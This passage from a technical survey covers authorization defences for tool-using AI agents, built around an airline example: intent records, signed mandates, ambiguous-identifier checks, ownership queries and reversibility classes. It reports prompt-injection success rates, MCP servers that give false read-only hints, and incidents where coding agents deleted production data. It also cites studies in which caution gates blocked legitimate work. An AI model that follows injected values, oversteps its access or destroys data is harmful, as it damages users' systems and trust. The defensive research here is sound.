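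Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% of the time with a defence that checked each call against a tool policy. The policy barely helped because the agent was using the expected tool. With a defence that detected and removed injected text, 2.4% of attacks succeeded when the injected text was an instruction, such as "Issue a refund of $1,074.99", and 12.1% succeeded when it was a false statement of fact, such as "The authorized refund total is $1,074.99".

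The wrong value can also come from a source the agent trusts. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a report to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. If a check only looks at where the address came from, it passes, because the directory is trusted. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares the address with the one the user authorized.

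In 50 test cases of this kind, a check on the source alone let all 50 wrong calls run, and IntentFlow blocked them all without blocking any of 50 legitimate calls. A simplified imitation of CaMeL also blocked all the wrong calls, but it rejected 16 of the legitimate ones because it required every value to appear word for word in the request. IntentFlow could resolve "my manager" using a list of aliases that the researchers had compiled by hand.

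These results assume a correct record of the user's intent, which the researchers supplied. IntentFlow mainly checks the values that determine whom or what a call affects. On a broader set of 200 attacks, 24 succeeded, all by changing content such as an email's subject or a file's text. The median decision took 63.6 milliseconds, not counting the model call that extracts the intent.

If the user did not give a value, the airline should state where it must come from. If u-204 had asked for "whatever refund I'm owed", int-310 could require the amount to come from the fare record and reject a figure from an email. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a model to judge each call and gives it a similar instruction, to count a value from a tool as support only if the user asked the agent to get it from that tool.

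### Signed payment mandates

The airline's own software wrote int-310, so the record is weak evidence if u-204 denies requesting the cancellation. A signature from the customer would be stronger evidence. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates.

If the customer is present, the agent assembles the purchase and the customer signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. If the agent has to act later, the customer signs an intent mandate in advance. u-204 could sign one that allows the agent to buy a Friday seat to Lisbon for at most $300 before noon on Thursday. The merchant can check the signature and the limits without trusting the agent, and neither the agent nor its operator can raise the price limit without invalidating the signature.

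The signature shows that someone with u-204's key approved this text, but not that u-204 read it or that the agent wrote down the request correctly. A signed mandate for "a reasonably priced flight" would be authentic but would place almost no limit on the agent. Mandates therefore work best for purchases, where price, item and deadline are easy to write as exact conditions, while a request like "Tidy up my inbox" has no such conditions to sign.

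### Vague requests and changes of plan

Suppose u-204 writes "sort out my trip, I can't travel on Friday". An intent that covers cancelling, rebooking and refunding both reservations would allow nearly everything the token allows. One that covers only reading them would be safe, but the agent would have to ask the user before changing anything. Vague requests were among the ordinary difficulties that led agents to overstep in AuthorizationBench, so interpreting them broadly is risky.

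When a request is unclear, the designs above mostly ask the user or refuse the call. Zhu and Wang's gateway asks for clarification when confidence is low, and MetaPermit denies high-risk calls when the request is ambiguous. Ameur and colleagues tested IntentFlow on 30 legitimate requests, many of which named a destination it could not resolve. IntentFlow ran only 14 of the 30 when it blocked every unresolved case, and 28 when it asked the user instead. However, the simulated user always answered correctly, which real people do not.

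Plans also change for good reasons. After learning that cancelling R-5113 costs $90, u-204 might write "then move it to Tuesday", which requires a tool that int-310 does not allow. The safe solution is to create a new approved intent from that message and let int-310 lapse. This works well when the user causes the change, because there is a new message to rely on. It is slower when the agent discovers the need itself, for instance if the airline's system requires it to cancel a seat upgrade before cancelling the flight. A tool result must not extend the agent's permissions, so the agent has to stop and ask the user.

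Explaining a refusal can reduce the disruption it causes. In 70 test cases where MetaPermit denied calls, agents completed 60% of the tasks when told the reason, 53% when told only that the system had denied the call, and 50% when given no explanation at all. The sample is small, but explaining a refusal takes little effort and does not give the agent any new permission.

### Permitted calls with a forbidden total

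A series of calls can exceed the user's request even if each call fits it. An agent allowed to refund up to $420 could issue the same refund five times. One allowed to look up a customer's record, but not to export the customer list, could look up 5,000 customers one at a time. CASA judges each requested tool independently, IntentFlow keeps no memory between calls, and MetaPermit's rules apply to one call at a time.

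Defenders respond by counting calls. The limit of one cancellation in int-310 works only if the tool server stores how many the agent has already made. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system that keeps such quotas and counts every attempt against them, even if the outcome is unknown, so an agent cannot gain extra attempts by causing errors. But *Agenra* acknowledges that the system cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy, and a user who asks for one refund is unlikely to think of forbidding more.

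## Refusing ambiguous identifiers

The approved intent int-310 lists R-5113 because u-204 typed that number. Many customers would instead write "cancel my flight next week", leaving a program to work out which reservation they mean. If u-204 has two flights that week, R-5113 and R-5120, the program may put the wrong one in the approved intent, and the cancellation would go through.

Two different faults can send a call with valid credentials to the wrong object. A reference is ambiguous if several objects fit it. Object-level authorization is missing if a program acts on an object without checking that the caller may use that particular one. Each fault needs its own check:

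| Request from u-204 | Reservations that fit | Owner | Check that catches the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my flight next week" | R-5113 and R-5120 | u-204 owns both | Counting the matches |
| "Cancel R-7040" | R-7040 only | u-311 | Comparing the owner with the verified user |

The airline should narrow the search to u-204's own reservations before it counts the matches. Otherwise, strangers' bookings will cause needless questions, and the count will reveal that those bookings exist.

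### The right tool with the wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested how often agents choose the right tool but use it on the wrong object. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing one of several people called Alex. Across 1,800 runs, no model chose the wrong tool. With four ordinary ways of presenting the tools, the models acted on the wrong object in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

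The researchers also tested a gate that scores how well each candidate fits the request, from 0 to 1. The agent may act only if

```text
best score > τ   and   best score − second-best score > δ
```

With τ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, scores of 0.90 and 0.85 would pass the first condition and fail the second, so the agent would have to ask. The experiment used instructions in the prompt instead of calculated scores.

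The gate eliminated wrong-object actions, but the share of completed tasks fell from about 74% to 31.7%. A stricter version, which also required evidence for each choice, completed 26.0%. Much of this caution was unnecessary, since the first gate held back in 68.3% of runs, while only about 8% of runs involved a request that nobody could have resolved without asking. The comparison also favors the gates because the ordinary methods did not let the agent ask a question.

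### When an agent may act

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from presupposition, the linguists' term for what a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. The philosopher David Lewis observed that listeners accept such a presupposition "provided that nobody objects", and for an agent, a tool result that contradicts the presupposition can serve as the objection.

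Under the paper's standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the act is in one of three states:

- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returned one.
- **Resolved:** the agent told the user that the claim was open, and the user decided it or explicitly authorized the act anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while it was still possible to undo the act.

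Let σ be the set of all situations consistent with what the agent has observed, and φ the set of situations in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if σ lies entirely within φ, refuted if the two sets have nothing in common, and open otherwise. A search that returns one reservation and `total_matches: 2` refutes the claim that only one fits. A search that returns one reservation and no total leaves the claim open, even if only one fits, so an agent that uses such a search has to ask every time to meet the standard.

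Disclosure only works for reversible actions, and agents often neglect it. In one test, 12 agents acted on an ambiguous request by taking an action they could undo. Eleven of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### Listing, counting or omitting the second record

To find out what makes agents stop, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates in the style of the Sophia Silva request. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record by ID and one irreversible action. Its system prompt stated only its role. The researchers kept the request the same and changed what the search returned. They ran 36 "earlier agents" from many vendors, 80 times each per variant, and ran the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026 on selected variants. The table shows how often the agents took the irreversible action:

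| Matching records | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents, pooled | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Two | The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| Two | The first, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
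| Two | The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(One earlier agent did not run the variant with the note.)

The earlier agents could see from the count that a second record existed, and most could report the count correctly when asked, yet 23 of the 36 still acted in more than half of their runs. Agents acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they had opened the second record and 73.9% of those in which they had not. The agents chose whether to look, so more cautious agents might be both likelier to open the record and less likely to act. But a similar pattern appeared within a single model. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95% and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. The model still acted in 96% of runs when only one record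 matched.

When a count revealed a second matching record, the newest models always opened it and never acted on the ambiguous request. When nothing signalled a second match, they acted about as often as they did when there was only one record. More capable models therefore make better use of a warning, but they can't compensate for the lack of one.

The reason a user gives for a request also affects whether agents act. In another set of tasks, users asked the agent to delete or close something and gave a false reason, such as "It is empty" about a folder with one file. The 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the reason was true acted in 28% of these runs with a count of the contents and 29% with a full listing. When the user gave no reason, they acted in 67% and 69%, so stating the reason seems to have prompted them to check it.

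Falsely denying that a competing record existed had the opposite effect. Among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on one record, the rate of acting with a count of two rose from 65% to 78% when the user added "There is only one" to an ambiguous request. A tool should therefore never accept a user's assurance in place of its own count.

### Why no agent can detect a match that its tools hide

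Suppose u-204 has only R-5113 in one case, and both R-5113 and R-5120 in another. The request is the same in both cases, and every lookup available to the agent returns only R-5113. Zhao and colleagues prove that until an agent asks a question, it cannot act less often in the second case than in the first.

The proof is by induction on the agent's moves. Each move depends only on the conversation and tool results so far. These are the same in both worlds at the start, so the agent makes each possible first move with the same probability in both. Any lookup then returns the same result, so the probabilities for the second move also match. This continues until the agent acts or asks.

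If the agent acts 80% of the time, it asks a needless question in 20% of runs in the first world and acts on an unresolved request in 80% of runs in the second. A prompt that makes it more cautious might change these error rates to 70% and 30%, but they always add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

If the lookups differ slightly between the two worlds, the agent's acting rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts. This distance is the largest difference between the worlds in the probability of any group of transcripts. For example, if an agent searches once and the result reveals the second booking one time in ten, its acting rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

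The newest models could tell when to act from a count of matching records, but not from a note that other records might match. With the note, they acted in 4% to 13% of runs when there was one record and in 3% to 14% when there were two. The note appeared in both cases, so it couldn't help them tell the cases apart. With the count, they acted in every run with one record and in none with two.

### Two customers with the same name and zip code

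Zhao and colleagues also tested the problem in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop. One of its tools looks up a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two customers in the original benchmark share both, so its tasks don't expose the fault. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on them.

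When the lookup returned the second customer first, agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23.2% of conversations with the original simulated users and 25.8% with users who also knew their own street address. These rates apply only when two customers share the details and the wrong one comes first, so they do not measure how often a real shop would make this mistake. Two of the newest models did little better, changing the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations.

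With users who knew their street, the researchers compared four versions of the lookup. The second column covers changes to the other customer's account, and the third covers conversations in which the agent revealed that customer's data, such as an email address or order number:

| Lookup | Wrong-account changes | Data revealed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
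| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, addresses partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

Without a second customer, agents completed 66.0% of tasks. Listing every match prevented most wrong changes, but agents often read both profiles and repeated the other customer's data. Masking reduced that but left street names visible. Agents then read out the choices, naming the other customer's street in 63.7% of the conversations where this was measurable.

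The street check works as follows:

1. The agent searches by name and zip code.
2. If two customers match, the server returns an error stating that it needs a street address. It returns no customer IDs.
3. The agent asks the user for their street and searches again.
4. The server returns an ID only if the street matches exactly one customer.

The zeros in the table follow from this design, because the agent never receives the other customer's ID or data. The informative result is that the extra question did not reduce completion, but the simulated users told the truth and knew their street. A stranger who knows a customer's address would also pass the check, so it does not replace a login.

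Such lookups are uncommon outside benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to examine 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly returned just the first match for a detail that several records can share. Three of the four were in benchmarks. A broader fault was more common. About two in five of the MCP and toolkit tools that limit their results did not indicate when more existed. Most of these return at least ten records, so they would list two customers with the same name but could leave out an eleventh. In 73 of these 85 tools, the underlying service did report that there were more results, but the tool's code discarded that information.

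### Objects that belong to someone else

Counting matches doesn't help if the model supplies the exact ID of another customer's reservation. Web developers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes two forms. In the horizontal form, a user reaches the data of another user with the same privilege level, as with R-7040. In the vertical form, a user reaches data that requires a higher privilege level.

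IDOR predates AI agents, but agents make it easier to trigger. A person using a website rarely knows another customer's reservation number, but an agent can pick one up from an email, a document or an earlier result. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends random IDs, which help against guessing but not when the ID appears in something the agent reads.

Several agent products had this fault in 2026. One was the official Python SDK for MCP, which had an experimental feature that let clients start long-running tasks. Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-52870* reports that the code looked up tasks by ID alone, so any connected client could read or cancel another client's tasks. The fixed version also limits each session's task list to its own tasks, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870*.

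Other products checked ownership in some places but not others. Grackle's MCP server left the check to each tool, and several tools that changed data omitted it. GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026) adds that the backend would not have caught the omission, because every request reached it under one shared key. MCPHub, a program that manages many MCP servers, restricted which servers users could see, but OSV's *CVE-2026-79750* (2026) reports that any ordinary user could run tools on other users' servers.

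A check that each developer has to remember will eventually be missing from some tool. Phoenix, in *How to Make Tool Calling Safe, Secure and With Guard Rails*, recommends putting the owner in the database query itself:

```text
Weak:    find reservation R-7040, then compare its owner with u-204
Strong:  find reservation R-7040 where the owner is u-204
```

The strong version finds nothing, so later code has no record to cancel. The reply is the same whether or not R-7040 exists. The owner's ID comes from the verified token. Phoenix also advises turning on the database's row-level rules, which would catch a query without an owner, and running an automatic test that tries to read another customer's record. Typed query parameters are no substitute, since a correctly formatted ID can still belong to someone else.

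### Accepting only IDs that the server returned

Models sometimes make up IDs. In one experiment in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), a Llama model supplied the job ID "12345" in 25 download calls, although no tool had given it that ID. The ownership check would usually stop a call with an invented ID, but not if the ID happens to match u-204's other reservation.

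The airline can prevent this by keeping a list of the reservation IDs that its search has returned to u-204 in session s-77. The cancellation tool then accepts only IDs on the list. It refuses names and descriptions such as "Friday flight" because a second matching booking could appear between the search and the cancellation, while R-5113 always identifies the same booking. If u-204 types a reservation ID, the server adds it to the list only if it belongs to one of that customer's reservations.

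The server should add IDs to the list only from the result's ID field. If it also added numbers found in free text, a note on a booking could put another ID on the list. The list's storage key needs to include the verified user and session, as the keys for state handles do.

This is a simple case of tracking where a value came from, as CaMeL does with its labels. Tracking is harder for other kinds of values. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a program that checks the source of each argument separately. With correct labels for every source, PACT blocked all attacks and completed all legitimate tasks in diagnostic tests. When software assigned the source labels on 20 real MCP tools, 77.4% were correct. A server doesn't have to guess whether it issued an ID, because it can look for an exact match.

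The list guarantees that the ID is real and belongs to the customer. But the model can still choose R-5120 when the customer meant R-5113, since a search returned both, so the customer has to choose between them.

### Production taken for a test database

A connection address is also an identifier, and a wrong one can affect every record at once. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), dated July 28, a developer let a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 repair the database structure of a personal website. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to database structure.

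To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all earlier changes in a disposable copy called a "shadow database". Prisma empties this database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma dropped all 22 of its tables.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists user accounts, reviews and almost 130 catalogue entries among the lost data. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer, who recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The developer had given the agent access to the live database, so the credential was valid. The command was a routine planning step, and a reviewer who did not know how Prisma uses the shadow address might have approved it.

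Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such cases tool failures. Prisma 8 has no shadow database, so there is no address field to fill in incorrectly. It also stores a marker in each database to record the current version of that database's structure. Each planned change specifies the version it starts from, and Prisma will not run it on a database with a different marker.

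The marker identifies a version rather than a particular database, so it does not always stop a mistake in the connection address. A test database and a live one can have the same structure, and then their markers match. Madden therefore overstates the protection by listing a wrong address among the mistakes that the marker stops.

A safer tool would require the environment as an explicit argument and check it against something outside the model's control. If the airline's agent calls a tool with `environment: "test"`, the server, not the model, chooses the address and credential for the test system. Before changing anything, the server reads a label stored in the database and refuses if the label is "production". The approved intent also has to name the environment, so that the model can't reach the production system just by passing "production".

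This would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, where the agent was working in the staging environment. A delete request marked "staging" would have failed when the server found that the volume belonged to production.

### Errors that state what to ask

An agent often follows the text of an error message, so a badly worded refusal can lead it to cause damage. Madden quotes database tools whose errors name the option that disables the protection, such as "Use --force". Older versions of Prisma suggested resetting the whole database when it was in a state they could not handle. An agent trying to finish its task may treat such a suggestion as the next step, even where a person may see it as a last resort.

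Messages with too little information cause a different problem. In the experiment that produced job ID "12345", a status tool could report that an ID was unknown at the address it had queried, without giving a cause or another place to look. In 102 replies, two models wrongly told the user that the job did not exist.

For u-204's request to cancel "my flight next week", the search could return:

```json
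{
  "error": "ambiguous_reservation",
  "total_matches": 2,
  "candidates": [
    { "reservation_id": "R-5120", "flight": "Madrid, Wednesday, December 9" },
    { "reservation_id": "R-5113", "flight": "Lisbon, Friday, December 11" }
  ],
  "next_step": "Ask the customer which flight to cancel."
}
```

The server can list both flights because both belong to u-204. If matches belong to different people, the server should withhold them and name the missing detail, as the street check does.

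The last line of the message doesn't enforce anything, and the agent now has two valid IDs. Earlier agents still acted in 20% of runs when both records were listed. The airline should therefore refuse to cancel either flight until u-204 sends a new message, then use that message to create an approved intent containing one reservation.

### The cost of extra questions

Asking before every action would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would make the agent tiresome to use. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling agents to ask if several records fit the request, none fits, or a record contradicts what the user said. When the count of matching records was two, the earlier agents acted 9% of the time with the line, down from 54% without it. But 16 of the 36 agents also mostly stopped acting when one record matched. Only seven still acted on one record and usually stopped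 at two.

A stricter rule did more harm in the retail benchmark. The researchers added a note to the lookup saying that other customers might match, and a policy saying that such a result did not establish who the user was. On tasks where only one customer matched, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol completed two of 80, down from 67. The policy required a detail unique to one account, such as an email address, but the simulated users had no email address to give.

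Asking also fails if the answer doesn't distinguish the records. In the retail tests, these two models made 14 changes to the wrong account after questioning whether it was the right one. Ten followed a user's reply that fitted both accounts, and the other four followed an instruction to continue with an account that the agent had called verified.

Most clarifying questions are needed only because the agent doesn't know whether there is a second match. If the server returns only the first match, a careful agent has to ask every time. If it also reports the number of matches, and one request in a hundred fits two reservations, the agent needs to ask only once per hundred requests. The airline can reduce the number of questions further by searching only the customer's own bookings and leaving out past flights.

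## Telling which actions cannot be undone

The airline cannot ask u-204 about every call, so it needs to know which mistakes it could undo. Sorting tools into those that read and those that write is not enough, because only some writes can be reversed. If the agent moves a passenger from seat 14C to 22A, it can reverse the change as long as 14C is still free. If it emails a passport number to a hotel, nobody can make the hotel's staff forget the number, even if they delete the email.

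### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly:

- The system recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The principal can already write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

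Cancelling R-5113 may fail the last two conditions. Even if the database keeps the whole booking, `svc-agent` may not have permission to recreate it at the old fare, and another customer may buy the seat within minutes. An audit log meets at most the first condition.

The third condition is the hardest to repair. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that sends an offer to a supplier and later withdraws it. The withdrawal does not reverse anything the supplier has already done in response. The agent's software does not control the supplier's actions, so the only protection is to control when outsiders first see a change.

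When the original state cannot be restored exactly, a further action may still compensate by reaching an acceptable but different one. For example, an agent could rebook u-204 on the same flight for a fee, under a new reservation number.

### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five levels, called Reversibility Classes. The examples here apply their definitions to the airline:

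| Class | Definition | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up R-5113 | Run |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private note after saving a copy | Run, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Cancelling a booking that the agent can remake for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
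| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking a customer's account | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, or a loss that nobody can recover or compensate | Emailing a passport number to a hotel | Never run without explicit approval |

The classes measure recovery, not harm. A cancellation in R2 can still make someone miss a funeral.

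Each tool has a record with a base class, which reflects the broadest effect the tool can have. Ordered rules can assign a lower class to calls with particular arguments. The first matching rule applies, and if none matches, the call keeps the base class. For example, if `cancel_reservation` had a preview mode that only calculated the refund, a rule could put calls with `preview: true` in R0. A rule that lowers the class should match only a narrow form of call that is known to be safe. Checking that dangerous words are absent is not enough, because even a database query that begins with SELECT can change data.

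A call to an unknown tool is classed as R4 unless a trusted server has described the tool's behaviour. The classification doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same class.

An operator can also lower a call to R1 by saving the prior state first. The operator must declare what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The call keeps its original class unless the software confirms the copy before the call runs. A saved file cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. The classifier checks only the declaration and the confirmation. It does not make the backup or test whether restoring it works.

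### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi published draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and put 333 of them in R0. A simple read/write rule would treat the other 203 alike, but Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of those in R4 and only 31 in R1. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and the labels are judgements, not measurements of what happens when the tools run.

The review of the labels was weak. Sufi rated 148 tools, but did so for 139 of them by approving, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The review agreed with the draft on 75 tools, gave 67 a higher class and gave six a lower one. Disagreement was greatest for R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Of the 31 tools that the draft lists as restorable, the review left only one in R1. An airline should therefore test an R1 label on its own systems before relying on it.

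Some of the disagreement comes from the unclear boundary between sending a message and triggering a notification. The specification puts a message intended for outsiders in R4. But if a change merely triggers an automatic notification, the specification classes the call by the change alone. A reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose a higher class.

### Replaying recorded runs

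Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes as a policy on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from AgentDojo and tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench that covers airline, retail and telecom customer service. A program counted the recorded calls at which each policy would have paused for approval.

The tested policy also has a session guard. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

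| Policy | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and the researchers could link it to a particular action in 29 of them. They left out the other 18, so the 29 out of 29 is not a general success rate. The last row shows that the improvement, 11 additional attack actions, came entirely from treating a web visit as a possible leak. This is reasonable because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site. But the rule is about data leaving the session, so it would probably help a read/write policy just as much.

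The classes also did not reduce the number of questions. In the 200 benign airline runs, the guard and the read/write rule each paused 332 times, which suggests that almost every change a customer-service agent makes is R2 or higher. The replay cannot show what would have happened after a pause, because nobody ran the agents again.

### MCP's four behaviour hints

A tool's own server could describe what the tool does, and since March 2025 MCP has had four optional hints for this. Model Context Protocol gives them these defaults:

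| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite, not just add | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints may destroy data, do more damage if called twice, and reach outsiders.

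However, "destructive" does not mean irreversible. The Model Context Protocol says that a tool with `destructiveHint` set to false makes only additive changes. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a server could accurately mark it as non-destructive even though it can't be undone. Deleting a backed-up file is destructive, but the file can be restored.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. Read-only tools became R0 and other open-world tools R4. Of the remaining tools, the non-destructive ones became R1 and the destructive ones R3. No combination of hints gives R2, because the hints don't cover whether compensation is possible. Among 481 tools with comparable hints, the class derived from the hints was higher than the draft label for 85 and lower for 33. Following the hints would have skipped an approval that the draft labels required for 20 tools and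 added one for 41. Since the draft labels are uncertain too, these differences do not show which source was right.

A more serious problem is that a malicious server can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and a client that trusts the hint may then skip its approval step. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Trusting a hint that a tool is destructive is safer than trusting a hint that it is read-only, because a false warning only leads to an unnecessary approval request. MCP's maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. If safety depends on a tool behaving as described, software such as the authorization layer or the runtime has to enforce that behavior.

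Non-malicious servers may also describe their tools incorrectly. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients disable or avoid a tool once its behaviour differs from its declaration.

Many servers provide no hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in MCP's official registry. About 26% of the tools had no hints, or 47% excluding one publisher that supplied almost half of them. Only 3.1% of all the tools carried an applicable warning that they were destructive.

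Marking a tool as destructive usually has no effect, even when the mark is correct. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect to MCP servers. In 39 of them, the mark did not change what happened to an ordinary call under the default settings. The researchers also paired destructive tools with the 25 applications in this group, and 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval.

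If applications followed MCP's cautious defaults and asked about every tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share without approval would fall to 5.4%. That remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose hints mark them as safe. Users would also be asked many more questions. Among tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

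### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach. Before a call runs, their program looks for a sequence of other calls that would undo it. An expert first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed. The program then checks those descriptions against the current data and scores each step:

| Relation between the call and its undo | Score |
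|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the call | *w* |
| The call is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the call at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The call sends something outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the expert's confidence in the description, from 0 to 1. A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no sequence exists. Suppose the expert sets *w* at 0.95 for remaking a cancelled booking. A loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855, so POLAR allows the cancellation, but a loss of 0.2 gives 0.76, so POLAR blocks it.

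Using current data has an advantage over looking only at a call's arguments. For example, the airline can remake R-5113 if the flight has forty free seats, but not if u-204 gave up the last one. Still, the sequence is only a hypothesis, because POLAR does not simulate the state after the call or test the undo.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on tau²-bench, attempting 150 runs per model in each of three domains. In the airline domain, the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and fell for the two that had scored best without POLAR. The score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The largest drop was in retail, where gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there because they affect the outside world, although customers have good reasons to request them. In the airline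 domain, `cancel_reservation` was among the tools POLAR blocked most.

The search may have contributed nothing to the gains. In a separate airline test with the model qwen3-8B, the researchers switched off every relation except exact reversal. No airline tool exactly reverses another, so POLAR refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Task scores do not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

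A low score should lead to a request for consent rather than a refusal, since u-204 may really want to cancel R-5113 even though the cancellation is hard to undo. POLAR has a setting that asks for consent, but Kang and colleagues found the surviving records too unreliable to report how well it worked.

### Why a better model cannot undo an action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes the request while the agent is working. They sort actions into four classes much like R0, R1, R2 and R4. Their main proposition gives the cost of each action that has already run and conflicts with the new request:

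- If the action changed nothing, there is no cost.
- If it is exactly reversible, the cost is that of running the inverse.
- If it is only compensable, the agent has to pay for compensation, and no algorithm can avoid this.
- If it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request.

The proof follows directly from the definitions of the four classes, so the proposition is more a clarification than a new result, but it has a practical consequence. Once an email has reached the hotel, a more capable model cannot unsend it. The effort needed to recover depends on the available tools, and only changing those tools can reduce it. A better model can still help beforehand by making fewer wrong calls or leaving irreversible calls until last.

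Zhai and colleagues also ran an experiment with simulated tools, in which the user revised the request just after the agent's first action that could not be exactly reversed. Their method rolls back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with the revision. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and produced results of similar quality.

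When the share of tools that were read-only or exactly reversible fell from 100% to 25%, the quality of the method's results fell from 3.70 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Some of that decline has another cause, because scores also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for agents that knew the revised request from the start.

Few agents can roll back their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability, and undoing effects on the outside world is even rarer.

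### Moving an action to a safer class

The airline can redesign its tools so that a mistake stays reversible for a while:

| Original action | Safer version | Class while protected | When the protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer's documents | Soft deletion: hide them for 30 days | R1 | A scheduled job erases them |
| Send an email | Save a draft | R1 | A person sends it |
| Send an email | Hold it in a queue for ten minutes | R1 | The server sends it |
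| Cancel R-5113 | Mark it for cancellation and keep the seat for an hour | R1 | The server releases the seat |
| Overwrite a private file | Take a snapshot first | R1 | The snapshot expires or an outsider sees the change |

All of these versions keep the three conditions true for longer: the old state still exists, the agent or the customer may return to it, and no outsider has acted on the change. The agent must have no way to shorten the waiting period or empty the bin. The protection also has to cover every route to the data. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, did not apply to the deletion of PocketOS's volume.

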